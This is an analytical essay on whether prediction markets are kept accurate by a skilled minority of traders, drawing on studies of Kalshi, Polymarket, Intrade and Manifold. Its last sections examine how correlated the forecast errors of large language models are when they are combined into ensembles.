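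Kalshi forecast 24 House of Representatives races less accurately than FiveThirtyEight's model, scoring 0.241 to the model's 0.192 (lower is better). Its contracts on these races opened six days before the election and attracted only $236,000. The result is consistent with the idea that accurate prices depend on profits large enough to attract good traders, but six days of trading is too little to rule out bad luck.

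Crane and Strumpf sorted the traders by how often they traded. The returns below are per dollar traded, after fees. The share of money on Trump is based on purchases of the two main presidential contracts.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Share of money on Trump | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
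| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

Crane and Strumpf warn against reading the returns as strong evidence of skill. About half of the difference in returns between customers who traded once and the rest comes from which candidate they backed, and one election isn't enough to tell whether backing the winner was skill or luck. People whose first bet went badly may also have stopped trading, which would leave them in the least active group.

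The main test was whether people's bets followed the politics of the place where they lived. Among traders with ten or fewer trades, those whose home zip code was ten percentage points more Republican put about five points more of their money on Republican candidates. The difference was three points for traders with 11 to 100 trades and 0.8 points for those with more than 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

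In Crane and Strumpf's model, a politically unrepresentative group of traders distorts the price only if their bets follow their politics. The distortion is roughly the group's political skew multiplied by how closely its bets follow its politics. Kalshi's trading volume came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, about 22 points below the national average. If all of that money had followed local politics as closely as the casual traders' money did, about 11 points of it would have shifted toward Democratic candidates. If it had followed local politics only as closely as the heavy traders' money did, the shift would have been about two points.

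One objection is that many heavy traders are dealers who buy on both sides and have no opinion to reveal. Crane and Strumpf found this partly right. Traders who bought on both sides made about four fifths of the heavy traders' purchases, and their bets showed no link to local politics. But heavy traders who stuck mainly to one side still showed a gap of about five points between Republican and Democratic areas. Frequent trading alone therefore did not remove partisanship, which was absent among those trading on price movements rather than betting on a winner.

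Kalshi's casual traders also had little one-sided bias for the heavy traders to correct. A new pair of contracts needs a buyer for each side, so when Trump's contract costs 57 cents, roughly its average on Kalshi, about 57% of the money goes on Trump whatever the buyers believe. Customers with 2 to 10 trades put 56% of their money on him, and those with 11 to 100 put 59%, both close to that figure. Only the one-trade customers were far from it, and they spent $3.4 million of the $169 million that went into the two main contracts. Heavy traders could easily outweigh them, but that is much less impressive than overcoming a bias that nearly everyone shares.

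Kalshi supplied the study's data without names, and Crane and Strumpf had to infer each trader's politics from how their zip code voted. They repeated the test using only zip codes where one party won more than three quarters of the vote, which should make the guess more reliable, and again found no significant gap among the heavy traders.

A more basic difficulty is that Kalshi's price closely followed prices on Polymarket, the Betfair betting exchange and British bookmakers' sites. A trader with no view of the election can profit by keeping Kalshi's price in line with the others. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can tell from their data who kept politics out of Kalshi's price, but not where the price was first set.

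### What happens when the exchange caps bets

PredictIt's $850 cap offers a rough test of how much an accurate price depends on large bets. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53%, between the poll-based models (50% to 51%) and the exchanges and bookmakers without such a cap (57% to 60%). Its Brier score for the national race, 0.219, also fell between those of the two groups.

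Crane and Strumpf also had records of 962 people who traded PredictIt's Trump–Clinton contracts in 2016, including some traders' party registration. Registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58%. This gap was much wider than any they inferred from the same kind of comparison across all of Kalshi's zip codes. The day before the election, which Trump won, PredictIt gave him a 22% chance.

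The direct comparison between parties covers only 239 people, because most traders were not registered with either major party. Some of the bets may also have been insurance. Traders who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign were more likely to buy Trump contracts than otherwise similar traders, and Crane and Strumpf suggest that they wanted some compensation if she lost. A donor who buys Trump contracts for this reason is not forecasting a Trump win, so such trades can distort a price without any wishful thinking.

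The cap may have caused PredictIt's weaker results, but PredictIt also had different customers and higher fees. The Iowa markets are a partial counterexample. They limit each trader to $500 in total, a tighter cap than PredictIt's, yet Gruca and Rietz cite research showing that Iowa prices were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time. A cap may do little harm when traders on either side of the price are evenly matched, because the good traders then have less to correct.

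New York's election betting markets had wealthy bettors and large stakes. From 1884 to 1940, the betting favourite won every presidential election but one. Crane and Strumpf found census records for 80 people whom newspapers had named as bettors in 1900. Bankers and brokers made up 44% of them, compared with 0.6% of the city's men, and individual wagers reached $10,000, or about $400,000 today. Such bettors could afford to correct a price. But the newspapers recorded only some of their bets, so nobody can tell whether a well-informed few were correcting the others or most bettors were well informed.

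### Skill and luck on Polymarket

Kalshi's heavy traders are a minority defined by activity. In *Prediction Market Accuracy*, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) tried to identify skill directly, using Polymarket's trading history. That history covered 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trading, according to the summary in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026). About 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer.

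The study used a sign-randomisation test to check whether an account chose its sides better than a coin flip would have. The test replaces each of the account's decisions to buy or sell with a coin flip and calculates what the account would have earned. Repeating this many times gives the range of profits that luck alone could produce from the same pattern of trading. An account counts as skilled if its real profit is higher than luck can easily explain.

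This is a better measure than profit alone, since a person can make a fortune on one lucky bet. The Jerusalem Post reported that only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits did better than their 10,000 simulations. Among 1.72 million accounts, some lucky ones will still pass the test, so it matters whether the accounts labeled skilled continued to do well.

LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that 44% of the traders identified as skilled in one sample of trades qualified again on trades outside it. Only about 3% of all accounts qualified as skilled, so 44% is far more than chance would produce. The Jerusalem Post puts the corresponding figure for mutual funds at about 10%. Still, more than half of the apparent experts did not qualify again, whether because their skill faded, because they had been lucky or because they made too few later trades to pass the test.

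Bossaerts and colleagues found less persistence, but they compared the same person's trading from one question to the next. The Polymarket test pools an account's trades, so someone who knows a lot about a few subjects can pass it without being reliable on a given new question.

Skill at choosing sides can also come from inside information rather than good judgment. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that may have traded on nonpublic information. An insider who learns of a decision before its announcement will pass the test and move the price in the right direction, but this is not evidence of whether unbiased people can correct a biased crowd when both have the same information.

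The skilled accounts appear to do only a minority of Polymarket's trading. The other accounts "generate most of the trading volume but do not systematically improve price accuracy", the researchers write in a passage quoted by Futurism's *Crowd Control*. In the Kalshi results, a similarly small group did nearly all the trading. Most of this difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their groups.

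Crane and Strumpf selected people for trading often, which guaranteed the group a large share of the volume. Gómez-Cram and colleagues selected people for choosing the right side, which many heavy traders fail to do. Pew Research Center found that about 11% of the Polymarket users it studied had made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. A third of these heavy traders lost more than $1,000, 27% gained more than that, and the typical one lost about $140. They would be in Crane and Strumpf's more active groups, but most would probably fail a test of skill. Gómez-Cram and colleagues also put market makers, who were about 0.1% of accounts, in a separate category. On Kalshi, by contrast, people who bought on both sides accounted for most of the heavy traders' trading.

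A small share of trading can also have a large effect on the price. Suppose that uninformed traders want to buy 1,000 contracts at the current price and other uninformed traders want to sell 900. Informed traders can keep the price from rising by selling the other 100, which makes them part of only a tenth of the trades. If the bias were one-sided, so that uninformed traders only wanted to buy, informed traders would have to take part in every trade.

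### How much of the money did the minority hold?

As a share of people, the three minorities are all small. Their financial weight varies far more.

| Market | Who counts as the minority | Share of traders | Financial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 1988 | People with offers close to the price on at least three days | 11% | About 25% of money invested |
| Kalshi, 2024 | People with more than 100 trades | 5% | 93% of volume |
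| Polymarket, 2023–2025 | Accounts that beat the coin-flip test | 3% | Apparently less than half of volume |

Trading volume is a poor measure of how much money a trader brings to a market. A trader who buys and sells the same contract ten times adds far more to volume than one who buys it once and waits, even if both started with the same amount. Crane and Strumpf's figures for Kalshi look different when only purchases are counted. Customers with more than 100 trades accounted for about 55% of the money spent buying the two main presidential contracts. Even that share may be too high, because an active trader can spend the same dollar several times.

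In the standing example, if the five calibrated members had 93% of the money and everyone bet by the Kelly rule, the price would be 51%, almost exactly right. If they had 55% of the money, the price would be 59%, and nearly half of the original error would remain. If everyone bet all their money, either share would bring the price down to 50%.

If the five held a quarter of the money, as Iowa's 22 marginal traders did, they would lower the price only to 65% under the Kelly rule, and not at all if everyone staked everything. If the marginal traders did keep Iowa's market accurate, they could do it with so little money only because Bush's and Dukakis's supporters were pushing prices in opposite directions.

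## When have markets stayed wrong?

Markets that stayed wrong can be more informative than accurate ones, because researchers can sometimes find out what stopped better traders from correcting the price. Occasionally those traders lacked the money. More often, nobody had both the right information and a good enough reason to trade on it.

### Optimism about other people's goals

On Manifold, a prediction-market site that uses play money, users often open markets on their own plans, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday, and other users bet on the outcome. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 of these personal markets. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but the answer was yes only 45.0% of the time, an overestimate of 4.4 points. For markets on outside events, such as elections and sport, the overestimate was 0.9 points. Among markets with final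 prices between 20% and 80%, the overestimate was 9.4 points for personal markets and 1.2 for the others.

Trading produced this one-sided bias. About 95% of the personal markets opened at 50%. During the first day, people other than the market's creator pushed the prices of outside events down by an average of 4.5 points, toward how often such events happen. They pushed prices on personal goals down by only 0.8 points, although people achieved fewer than half of these goals too. Where the creator never traded, the others pushed the price up by 0.7 points.

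Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the other traders wanted the person to succeed or knew little beyond the stated goal and treated it as evidence of what would happen. Prices showed no clear optimism when the question was about something the person would not want, such as a relapse. Traders who had dealt with the creator before picked the winning side about as often as strangers did.

In personal markets, the best-informed trader was the creator, whose goal the market was about. Creators' orders supplied 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome in these markets, compared with 9% in markets on outside events. But 40% of these creators never traded, and nearly half of their contribution came on the last day.

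Traders didn't need inside knowledge to correct the average bias, though. Personal markets priced at 50% a week before closing resolved yes only 39% of the time. Someone who bet no on all of them at even odds would have won 61% of the bets and gained 22 mana for every 100 staked, ignoring the effect of their own bets on the price. The potential winnings were tiny, which may be why nobody corrected it. In the median personal market, everyone except the creator spent a total of 383 mana, or less than $4 at the rate Manifold charged in early 2024.

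Removing the bias would also have improved the forecasts very little. Chen and colleagues learned a correction from markets that closed before 2025 and applied it to later ones. It lowered the Brier score of personal markets by 1.5%, too little to distinguish from no improvement. The prices' main weakness was that they poorly separated people who would succeed from those who would fail, and adjusting the average can't correct that.

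### A forecast that was always too high

Biased information can also enter a market from a source that every trader can consult. Ackert, Church and Zhang tested this with groups of eight students in *The Effect of Forecast Bias on Market Behavior* (1999), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper. In each of twelve periods, the students traded an asset that paid a random amount, averaging $1,200 in experimental money and typically varying by $400. Before trading, each student could buy a forecast of the payout for $100.

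The forecast was typically within about $30 of the actual payout, but the researchers added $200 to it in some markets and $400 in others. They didn't tell the students about this, but they announced the payout after every period, so anyone who had bought the forecast could see how far off it was and subtract that amount next time.

Students who had already taken part in one such market handled the $200 bias well. In 23 of 24 periods, the last price was closer to the corrected forecast than to $1,200, the best guess of someone with no forecast. With the $400 bias, this happened in only 8 of 24 periods, and experience hardly helped. In a typical period, about half the students in the $400 markets bought the forecast, compared with three quarters in the other markets. In a later questionnaire, students who had seen the $400 bias described the forecast as inaccurate and of little use, although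 subtracting $400 would have made it as informative as the others.

Prices in these markets stayed near $1,200 instead of ending up $400 too high, so the large bias led traders to ignore good information rather than copy the error. Experienced students in the $400 markets who bought the forecast earned less than those who did not, so traders had no sign from their profits that ignoring it was a mistake. The results for experienced traders come from only two markets per condition, or sixteen students, so it is uncertain how large a bias must be before traders give up on a source.

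### Random trades that lasted for weeks

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, deliberately created pricing errors. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose at random whether to raise the price by five points, lower it by five points or leave it alone in each of 817 Manifold markets. Their trades contained no information, so in an efficient market other traders should have reversed the price changes.

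The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down began at 10 points. It narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days, so less than half of the effect had reversed by then.

Rasooly and Rozzi's own model may explain why. Their simulated traders have limited money and dislike risk, so even when their beliefs are fixed, a group of eleven reverses only about 40% of a five-point push. Someone who sees a market at 55% can't tell whether an expert or a coin flip set that price. If traders also treat the price as evidence, they reverse less of the push, and if they trust it completely, they reverse none of it, because they adopt whatever price they see as their belief.

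Traders also had almost nothing to gain from checking the price. The researchers used only markets that they could move five points for 200 mana or less, which was $2 at the time. Someone who knew that a price of 55% should be 50% could expect to make at most about 10 cents in such a market by trading it back to 50%.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number reversed 33% of the push within a week, and the rest reversed 17%. Markets also recovered faster when the same question appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site (47% against 23%), though the evidence for this difference is weaker. A second forecast gives traders an independent reason to doubt the price. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars. Prices there seemed to recover faster, but the effect of the push was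 still visible six days later.

Manifold's prices are nevertheless well calibrated overall. After 60 days, each price was still about three points from where it would otherwise have been, but an error of that size adds only about 0.001 to the Brier score. The pushes also went both ways, so they cancelled out in the site's average. A shared bias of three points would be just as hard to notice in any one market, but it would remain in the average.

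### Manipulators in the laboratory

In earlier experiments, traders coped much better with deliberate distortion. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in 2006 in which some traders earned more if the price was high. Prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators. The other traders seem to have allowed for the manipulators' aims by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade.

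Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, gave a theoretical reason why manipulation might even make prices more accurate. They added a manipulator to a market like Kyle's. The other traders know roughly what price the manipulator wants on average and allow for it, so that average doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's aim acts like extra noise trading, which attracts more informed traders.

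This argument depends on traders expecting the distortion. Traders on Manifold had no reason to suspect that two economists were moving prices at random, and they had little to gain from finding out. Likewise, traders can discount a shared bias only if they know about it.

The laboratory evidence is also less settled than the 2006 result suggests. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter presented experimental evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter had adapted their design from a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, in which trading combined information held by different people. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that an attempt to replicate that experiment with many more observations largely failed, although a modified design worked. If a market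 does not reliably combine its traders' information, manipulators' failure to make it worse is less impressive.

### The trader who held Intrade's price

Traders outside the laboratory may see an error but lack the money to correct it. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange with about 6,300 accounts in that market. One trader supplied a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks before the election and lost nearly $7 million when Barack Obama won.

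On the afternoon of election day in 2012, Intrade had open offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Trading records show that one trader made most of these offers. As results came in, Obama's price rose on the Betfair exchange but stayed near 70% on Intrade. The trader spent over $375,000 in ninety minutes to keep it there. The trader withdrew the offers at about 9 p.m. New York time, as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state still voting. Intrade's price then jumped to Betfair's level.

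At half past seven, buying enough contracts to break through the barrier would have cost a little over $100,000. That was a small sum for an election market with $230 million in wagers, but traders could not quickly send funds to Intrade. Only those with money already in their accounts could correct the price that evening.

For months before the election, Obama's price had also been five to ten points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. Traders could have bought his contracts on Intrade and sold them on Betfair, which should have brought the prices together. But this required a deposit on each exchange large enough to cover the worst possible loss there, and it exposed traders to changes in the exchange rate between dollars and pounds. These familiar limits to arbitrage allowed the mispricing to persist.

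By the definition that Forsythe and colleagues used in Iowa, the Intrade trader would almost certainly have counted as a marginal trader, one of the people who set the price. Nearly three quarters of this person's trading came from offers posted at the current price that other people then accepted. Marginal traders are influential because of how they trade and how much money they have, and neither guarantees that they are unbiased.

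The trader's motive is uncertain, but Rothschild and Sethi think it was probably to make Romney's campaign look healthier to donors and voters. Someone who only thought Romney was underpriced should have bought his contracts on Betfair, where they were cheaper, although Betfair was harder for Americans to use.

Rothschild and Sethi also found that 87% of Intrade's traders never switched the candidate they were backing, and they attribute much of this to wishful thinking. Only 6% of accounts, with 15% of the trading, were willing to bet on either side without leaning strongly toward one. Sticking to one side is a poor test of bias, so these figures are weak evidence against the idea that unbiased traders set prices. In the standing example, the five calibrated members would only ever sell, because the price is always too high, and would count as completely biased on this measure.

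Even so, Intrade's forecasts over the whole campaign were about as well calibrated as sophisticated polling averages. The large trader's effect was clearest over a few hours, and people who followed the election could compare Intrade's prices with those on other exchanges.

A similar case in 2024 ended differently. Late in the campaign, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an unidentified bettor had put about $30 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket and moved the price, and many people suspected manipulation. The bettor was a French trader who had paid for private polls, and he made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won. One election can't establish that the polls gave him a real advantage. While he was betting, other traders saw one very rich person who kept buying the Republican, much as they had on Intrade. They couldn't tell from the trades whether to bet against him or follow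 him. A cap on large bets would have kept both him and the Intrade bettor from moving the price, whichever of them was right.

### Tennis betting in football years

If a few good traders are enough, a market's prices should not become much less accurate when ordinary bettors leave. Brown and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* using the Queen's Club tennis tournament, which takes place in London every June and clashes with football's World Cup or European Championship in even-numbered years. They compared Betfair's prices on 271 matches from three years with a clash and three without.

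In football years, bets were 18% less frequent before matches and 15% less frequent during play. The average bet size did not change noticeably, so there were probably fewer people betting, rather than the same people betting more cautiously. The errors in prices were 13% larger before matches and 16% larger during them.

These figures measure the average distance between the price and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Unlike the Brier score, this measure can favour a price that differs from the true probability. For a player with a 70% chance of winning, a price of 70% is 42 points from the result on average, while a price of 100% is only 30 points away. Errors also grow when favourites happen to lose, even if the prices were accurate.

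Another of Brown and Yang's tests suggests that this may have mattered. Favourites won more often than their prices implied in ordinary years, but about as often as implied in football years, so on this measure calibration was better when there were fewer bettors. Prices in ordinary years were better at separating winners from losers, however. There were also only three tournaments of each kind, so favourites may just have had a good run in the ordinary years. The millions of price readings can't rule that out, because they come from only 271 matches.

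If the effect is real and tennis knowledge is spread thinly across thousands of bettors, it would count against the marginal-trader hypothesis, because each bettor who switches to football takes some of that knowledge away. The best reply is that the few good traders need the other bettors' money. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a blog post, points out that informed traders have to win enough from everyone else to cover the exchange's commission before trading is worthwhile. On this explanation, casual bettors leave for the football, the profits shrink, and some of the experts stop studying tennis. Brown and Yang had no record of who placed each bet, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

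If the bias is one-sided, removing half of the ninety-five biased traders in the running example would roughly halve the money the five calibrated traders need to correct the price. It would also halve what they could win by doing so. Traders may therefore have the least incentive to correct the errors that are easiest to correct.

### Accuracy without marginal traders

*The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many*, the classroom study mentioned at the start, is a more direct challenge. Students guessing an exam average matched the accuracy of the Iowa markets without any trading. Those with better marks did not guess more accurately, and those who guessed well once did not tend to do so again. The accuracy seems to have come from the crowd as a whole, not from a stable group of experts within it.

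This shows that a group can be accurate without marginal traders, but not that Iowa's marginal traders had no errors to correct. A simple mean works well for guessing an exam average because every student has sat the exam and has some idea of how hard it was, and if some guess too high, others will probably guess too low. But people forecasting an election have a reason to lean one way. A fairer test would check whether trading beats the average on a task where most of the class errs in the same direction.

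The study also criticizes a 1989 experiment by Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber that provides some of the best support for the hypothesis. Less biased people traded more aggressively in laboratory markets and correctly predicted that they would do better than the others. If good forecasters know that they are good, they can give themselves more weight without anyone having to identify them. But the experimenters asked for these predictions after trading had finished. By then, people who had made several profitable trades could guess that they had done well, so their answers don't show that they knew beforehand. The less biased people's more aggressive trading is harder to dismiss as evidence.

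### Profit without better forecasts

The remaining defence of the hypothesis is that good traders gain influence over time. Even if a calibrated minority starts with too little money to set the price, it should win money from the majority until it can. Rothschild and Sethi suggest that such transfers of wealth may help explain why election markets do well despite having so many partisan traders.

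Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades, which Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises, found that ordinary traders on Polymarket picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Among human traders, skill at picking the winning side was almost unrelated to skill at getting a good price, and the price mattered more for profit.

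A trader who buys contracts at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time gains an average of 5 cents per contract. A trader who waits until the price reaches 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even. According to Quantpedia, automated traders bought on average more than eight days before a question was settled, and casual traders about three days before. This difference in timing accounted for about 70% of the automated traders' advantage. The rest came from posting offers for others to accept, so that the others paid the gap between buying and selling prices.

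However, how often traders pick winners doesn't measure how well they forecast. In the standing example, the five calibrated members would sell at 70 cents and be on the winning side half the time, no more often than Polymarket's automated traders, but they would still make an average of 20 cents a contract. A trader who buys only at 95 cents could be right 94% of the time and lose money. Many ordinary traders on Polymarket picked winners because they traded when the outcome was already fairly clear, so their losses don't show that good forecasters lose.

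No type of trader chose the right side more often than prices implied, and this result is harder to answer. The five would do so easily, because a price of 70% implies a 30% chance for their side, which wins half the time. If the automated traders had been correcting errors like this one, they too should have been right more often than prices implied.

Della Vedova's method may miss some forecasting skill because it counts buying early as good execution. Someone who buys at 50 cents, days before the price rises to 85, may have made a better forecast than everyone else. Averages for whole types of trader can also hide a few skilled people, and researchers who tested individual Polymarket accounts against coin flips did find some. Even so, traders on Polymarket make money through patience and speed as well as judgment. A calibrated trader who always accepts other people's offers could lose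 the gains from a small advantage by paying worse prices, and slowly lose influence to a program that makes no forecast of the event.

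## How similar are the errors of AI forecasters?

The members of an AI ensemble tend to come from a few developers and to have been trained on much the same text, so they could be wrong on the same questions even if each is a good forecaster.

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten leading AI bots with ten professional forecasters. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The points are 100 times the difference in log score, so a 20-point lead means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals.

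ForecastBench provides similar evidence. The benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets, generates others from databases, and keeps adding new ones, according to Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the superforecasters' results date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was.

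### What averaging can remove

Suppose each member's forecast misses an event's true probability by a bias that all members share, plus a random error of typical size σ. If the random errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the average of *N* members is

bias² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

Members share part of their random error, ρσ², on the same questions, and averaging does not reduce it. The rest, (1 − ρ)σ², is independent across members, and averaging divides it by *N*. Adding members therefore reduces only the independent part of the random error and does not reduce the shared bias.

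Suppose again that the ninety-five biased members' forecasts have a standard deviation of ten points around 70%. A single member typically misses the true 50% by 22.4 points (the square root of 20² + 10²). If the members' random errors are independent, the average of all ninety-five misses by 20.0 points. If those errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.7, it misses by 21.7 points, and the average of ten members misses by about the same amount.

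The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have the same random error:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

This formula does not account for bias. A correlation measures whether two members' errors rise and fall together around their own averages, so a constant error of 20 points has no effect on it. An ensemble could have a hundred effective forecasters and still be 20 points too high on every question.

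### Copies of one model

Begin and colleagues measured ρ among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by comparing which questions each copy got wrong. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer. The correlation was 0.70, so ten copies carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies were all correct or all wrong on far more questions than they would have been if their errors were independent.

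Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies that traded on the answers were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The effective number of independent copies stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

Developers can make copies of a model differ by raising the temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy by about two points. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21 and ten copies had an effective number of 3.4 forecasters, but accuracy dropped to 62%. The effective number doesn't measure accuracy, so a developer can raise it just by making the forecasters worse.

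Mixing models made the errors less similar. Across four families of small models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), the correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for runs of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. Even so, ten members with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent members.

These figures may be too high for ordinary forecasting. TruthfulQA is built from misconceptions that are common online, and these can mislead every model trained on online text. Its questions also have known answers, so the models were recalling facts rather than estimating the probability of an event. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of late 2026.

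### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, and then learns from examples of good answers. Then, in preference training, developers give it pairs of answers and make it more likely to produce the kind that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved before and after preference training with direct preference optimization, a common method.

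| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Princeton versions) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |

The Princeton versions started from identical weights and differed only in preference training, so it is a likely cause of the increase. But they are weak evidence of the size of the effect, because before preference training the model was right 54% of the time when guessing would give 50%, and copies that are mostly guessing have few errors in common. The Tulu models, whose correlations rose by 0.24 and 0.28, are a better guide to the size.

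Copies of a model can become more correlated without the group's answers getting worse. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. The correlation between copies is then 0.16. If training makes the model more consistent, so that these rates become 95% and 5%, the correlation rises to 0.81. A majority vote among many copies gives the same answers in both cases, because the model's most common answer to each question has not changed.

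The group loses a warning that it might be wrong. If an ensemble used the share of copies choosing an answer as its probability, its confidence in answers that are right half the time would rise from 70% to 95%. Some of the measured increase in correlation may reflect this kind of greater agreement. The temperature results fit that explanation, since less random answers also had more correlated errors.

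The before-and-after comparisons used copies of a single model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

### Models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, the average pair agreed in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

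Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the comparison counts only questions that both get wrong. But the one-third agreement expected from random choice is too low a baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

Models from the same company, or with the same design, agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In an ensemble of the best available models, the members most likely to notice an error may therefore also be the most likely to share it. But part of this pattern could come from the questions. Strong models mainly miss the hardest questions and those with a mistaken answer key, and both kinds can lead good models to choose the same wrong option.

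*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured correlations in actual forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of the models had probably seen some of the outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence.

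Spiro concludes that the three models work like a "single oracle with noise". The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If an event has a 50% chance, every sensible forecaster will be about 50 points too low on this measure when it happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. If two forecasters estimate the chances of such events without bias, each with an independent random error of ten points, their errors on this measure will still have a correlation of 0.96.

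Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people forecasting the same questions. Using the effective-number formula for forecasts would require measuring errors against each event's true probability, which nobody knows. Begin and colleagues' questions don't have this problem because each has a definite answer that a well-informed member could know.

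*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' forecasts with each other instead of with outcomes, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 come from different companies but gave very similar probabilities. Grok 4 and an open model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from the rest. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest member to replace in the best five-forecast team.

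The researchers collected evidence on each question in advance and put it into a fixed prompt, so some of the similarity in the models' errors may come from that evidence. The sample is also small, and the researchers trust their ranking of the models' contributions more than the exact sizes.

### How much disagreement is worth

Aitchison and colleagues also set out an identity that shows exactly how much disagreement is worth. For squared error, and so for the Brier score,

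error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean.

In the standing example, the hundred members have an average Brier score of 0.288. Their forecasts hardly differ, so the second term, which measures disagreement, is only 0.002, and the mean forecast of 69% scores 0.286. In the two-sided version, 48 members forecast 70%, 47 forecast 30% and five forecast 50%. Their average score is also 0.288, but the disagreement term is 0.038, so the mean forecast scores 0.250, the best possible score for these events.

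An ensemble of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 is closer to the first case than the second, because its members give nearly the same forecast and so can't cancel each other's errors. This is harmless if the forecast is right. The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, so very accurate members that agree will still beat inaccurate members that disagree.

### Which way do the errors point?

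Spiro's results show the direction of the models' errors more clearly than the correlation between them. On average, Claude's forecasts were 7 percentage points higher than the rate at which events happened, GPT-4o's 12 points higher, and Gemini's 14 points higher. With 568 questions, chance would usually produce a gap of no more than two or three points. All three models leaned towards yes, and the average of their forecasts was 11 points too high. If the models had memorised any outcomes, the measured bias would be smaller than the real one.

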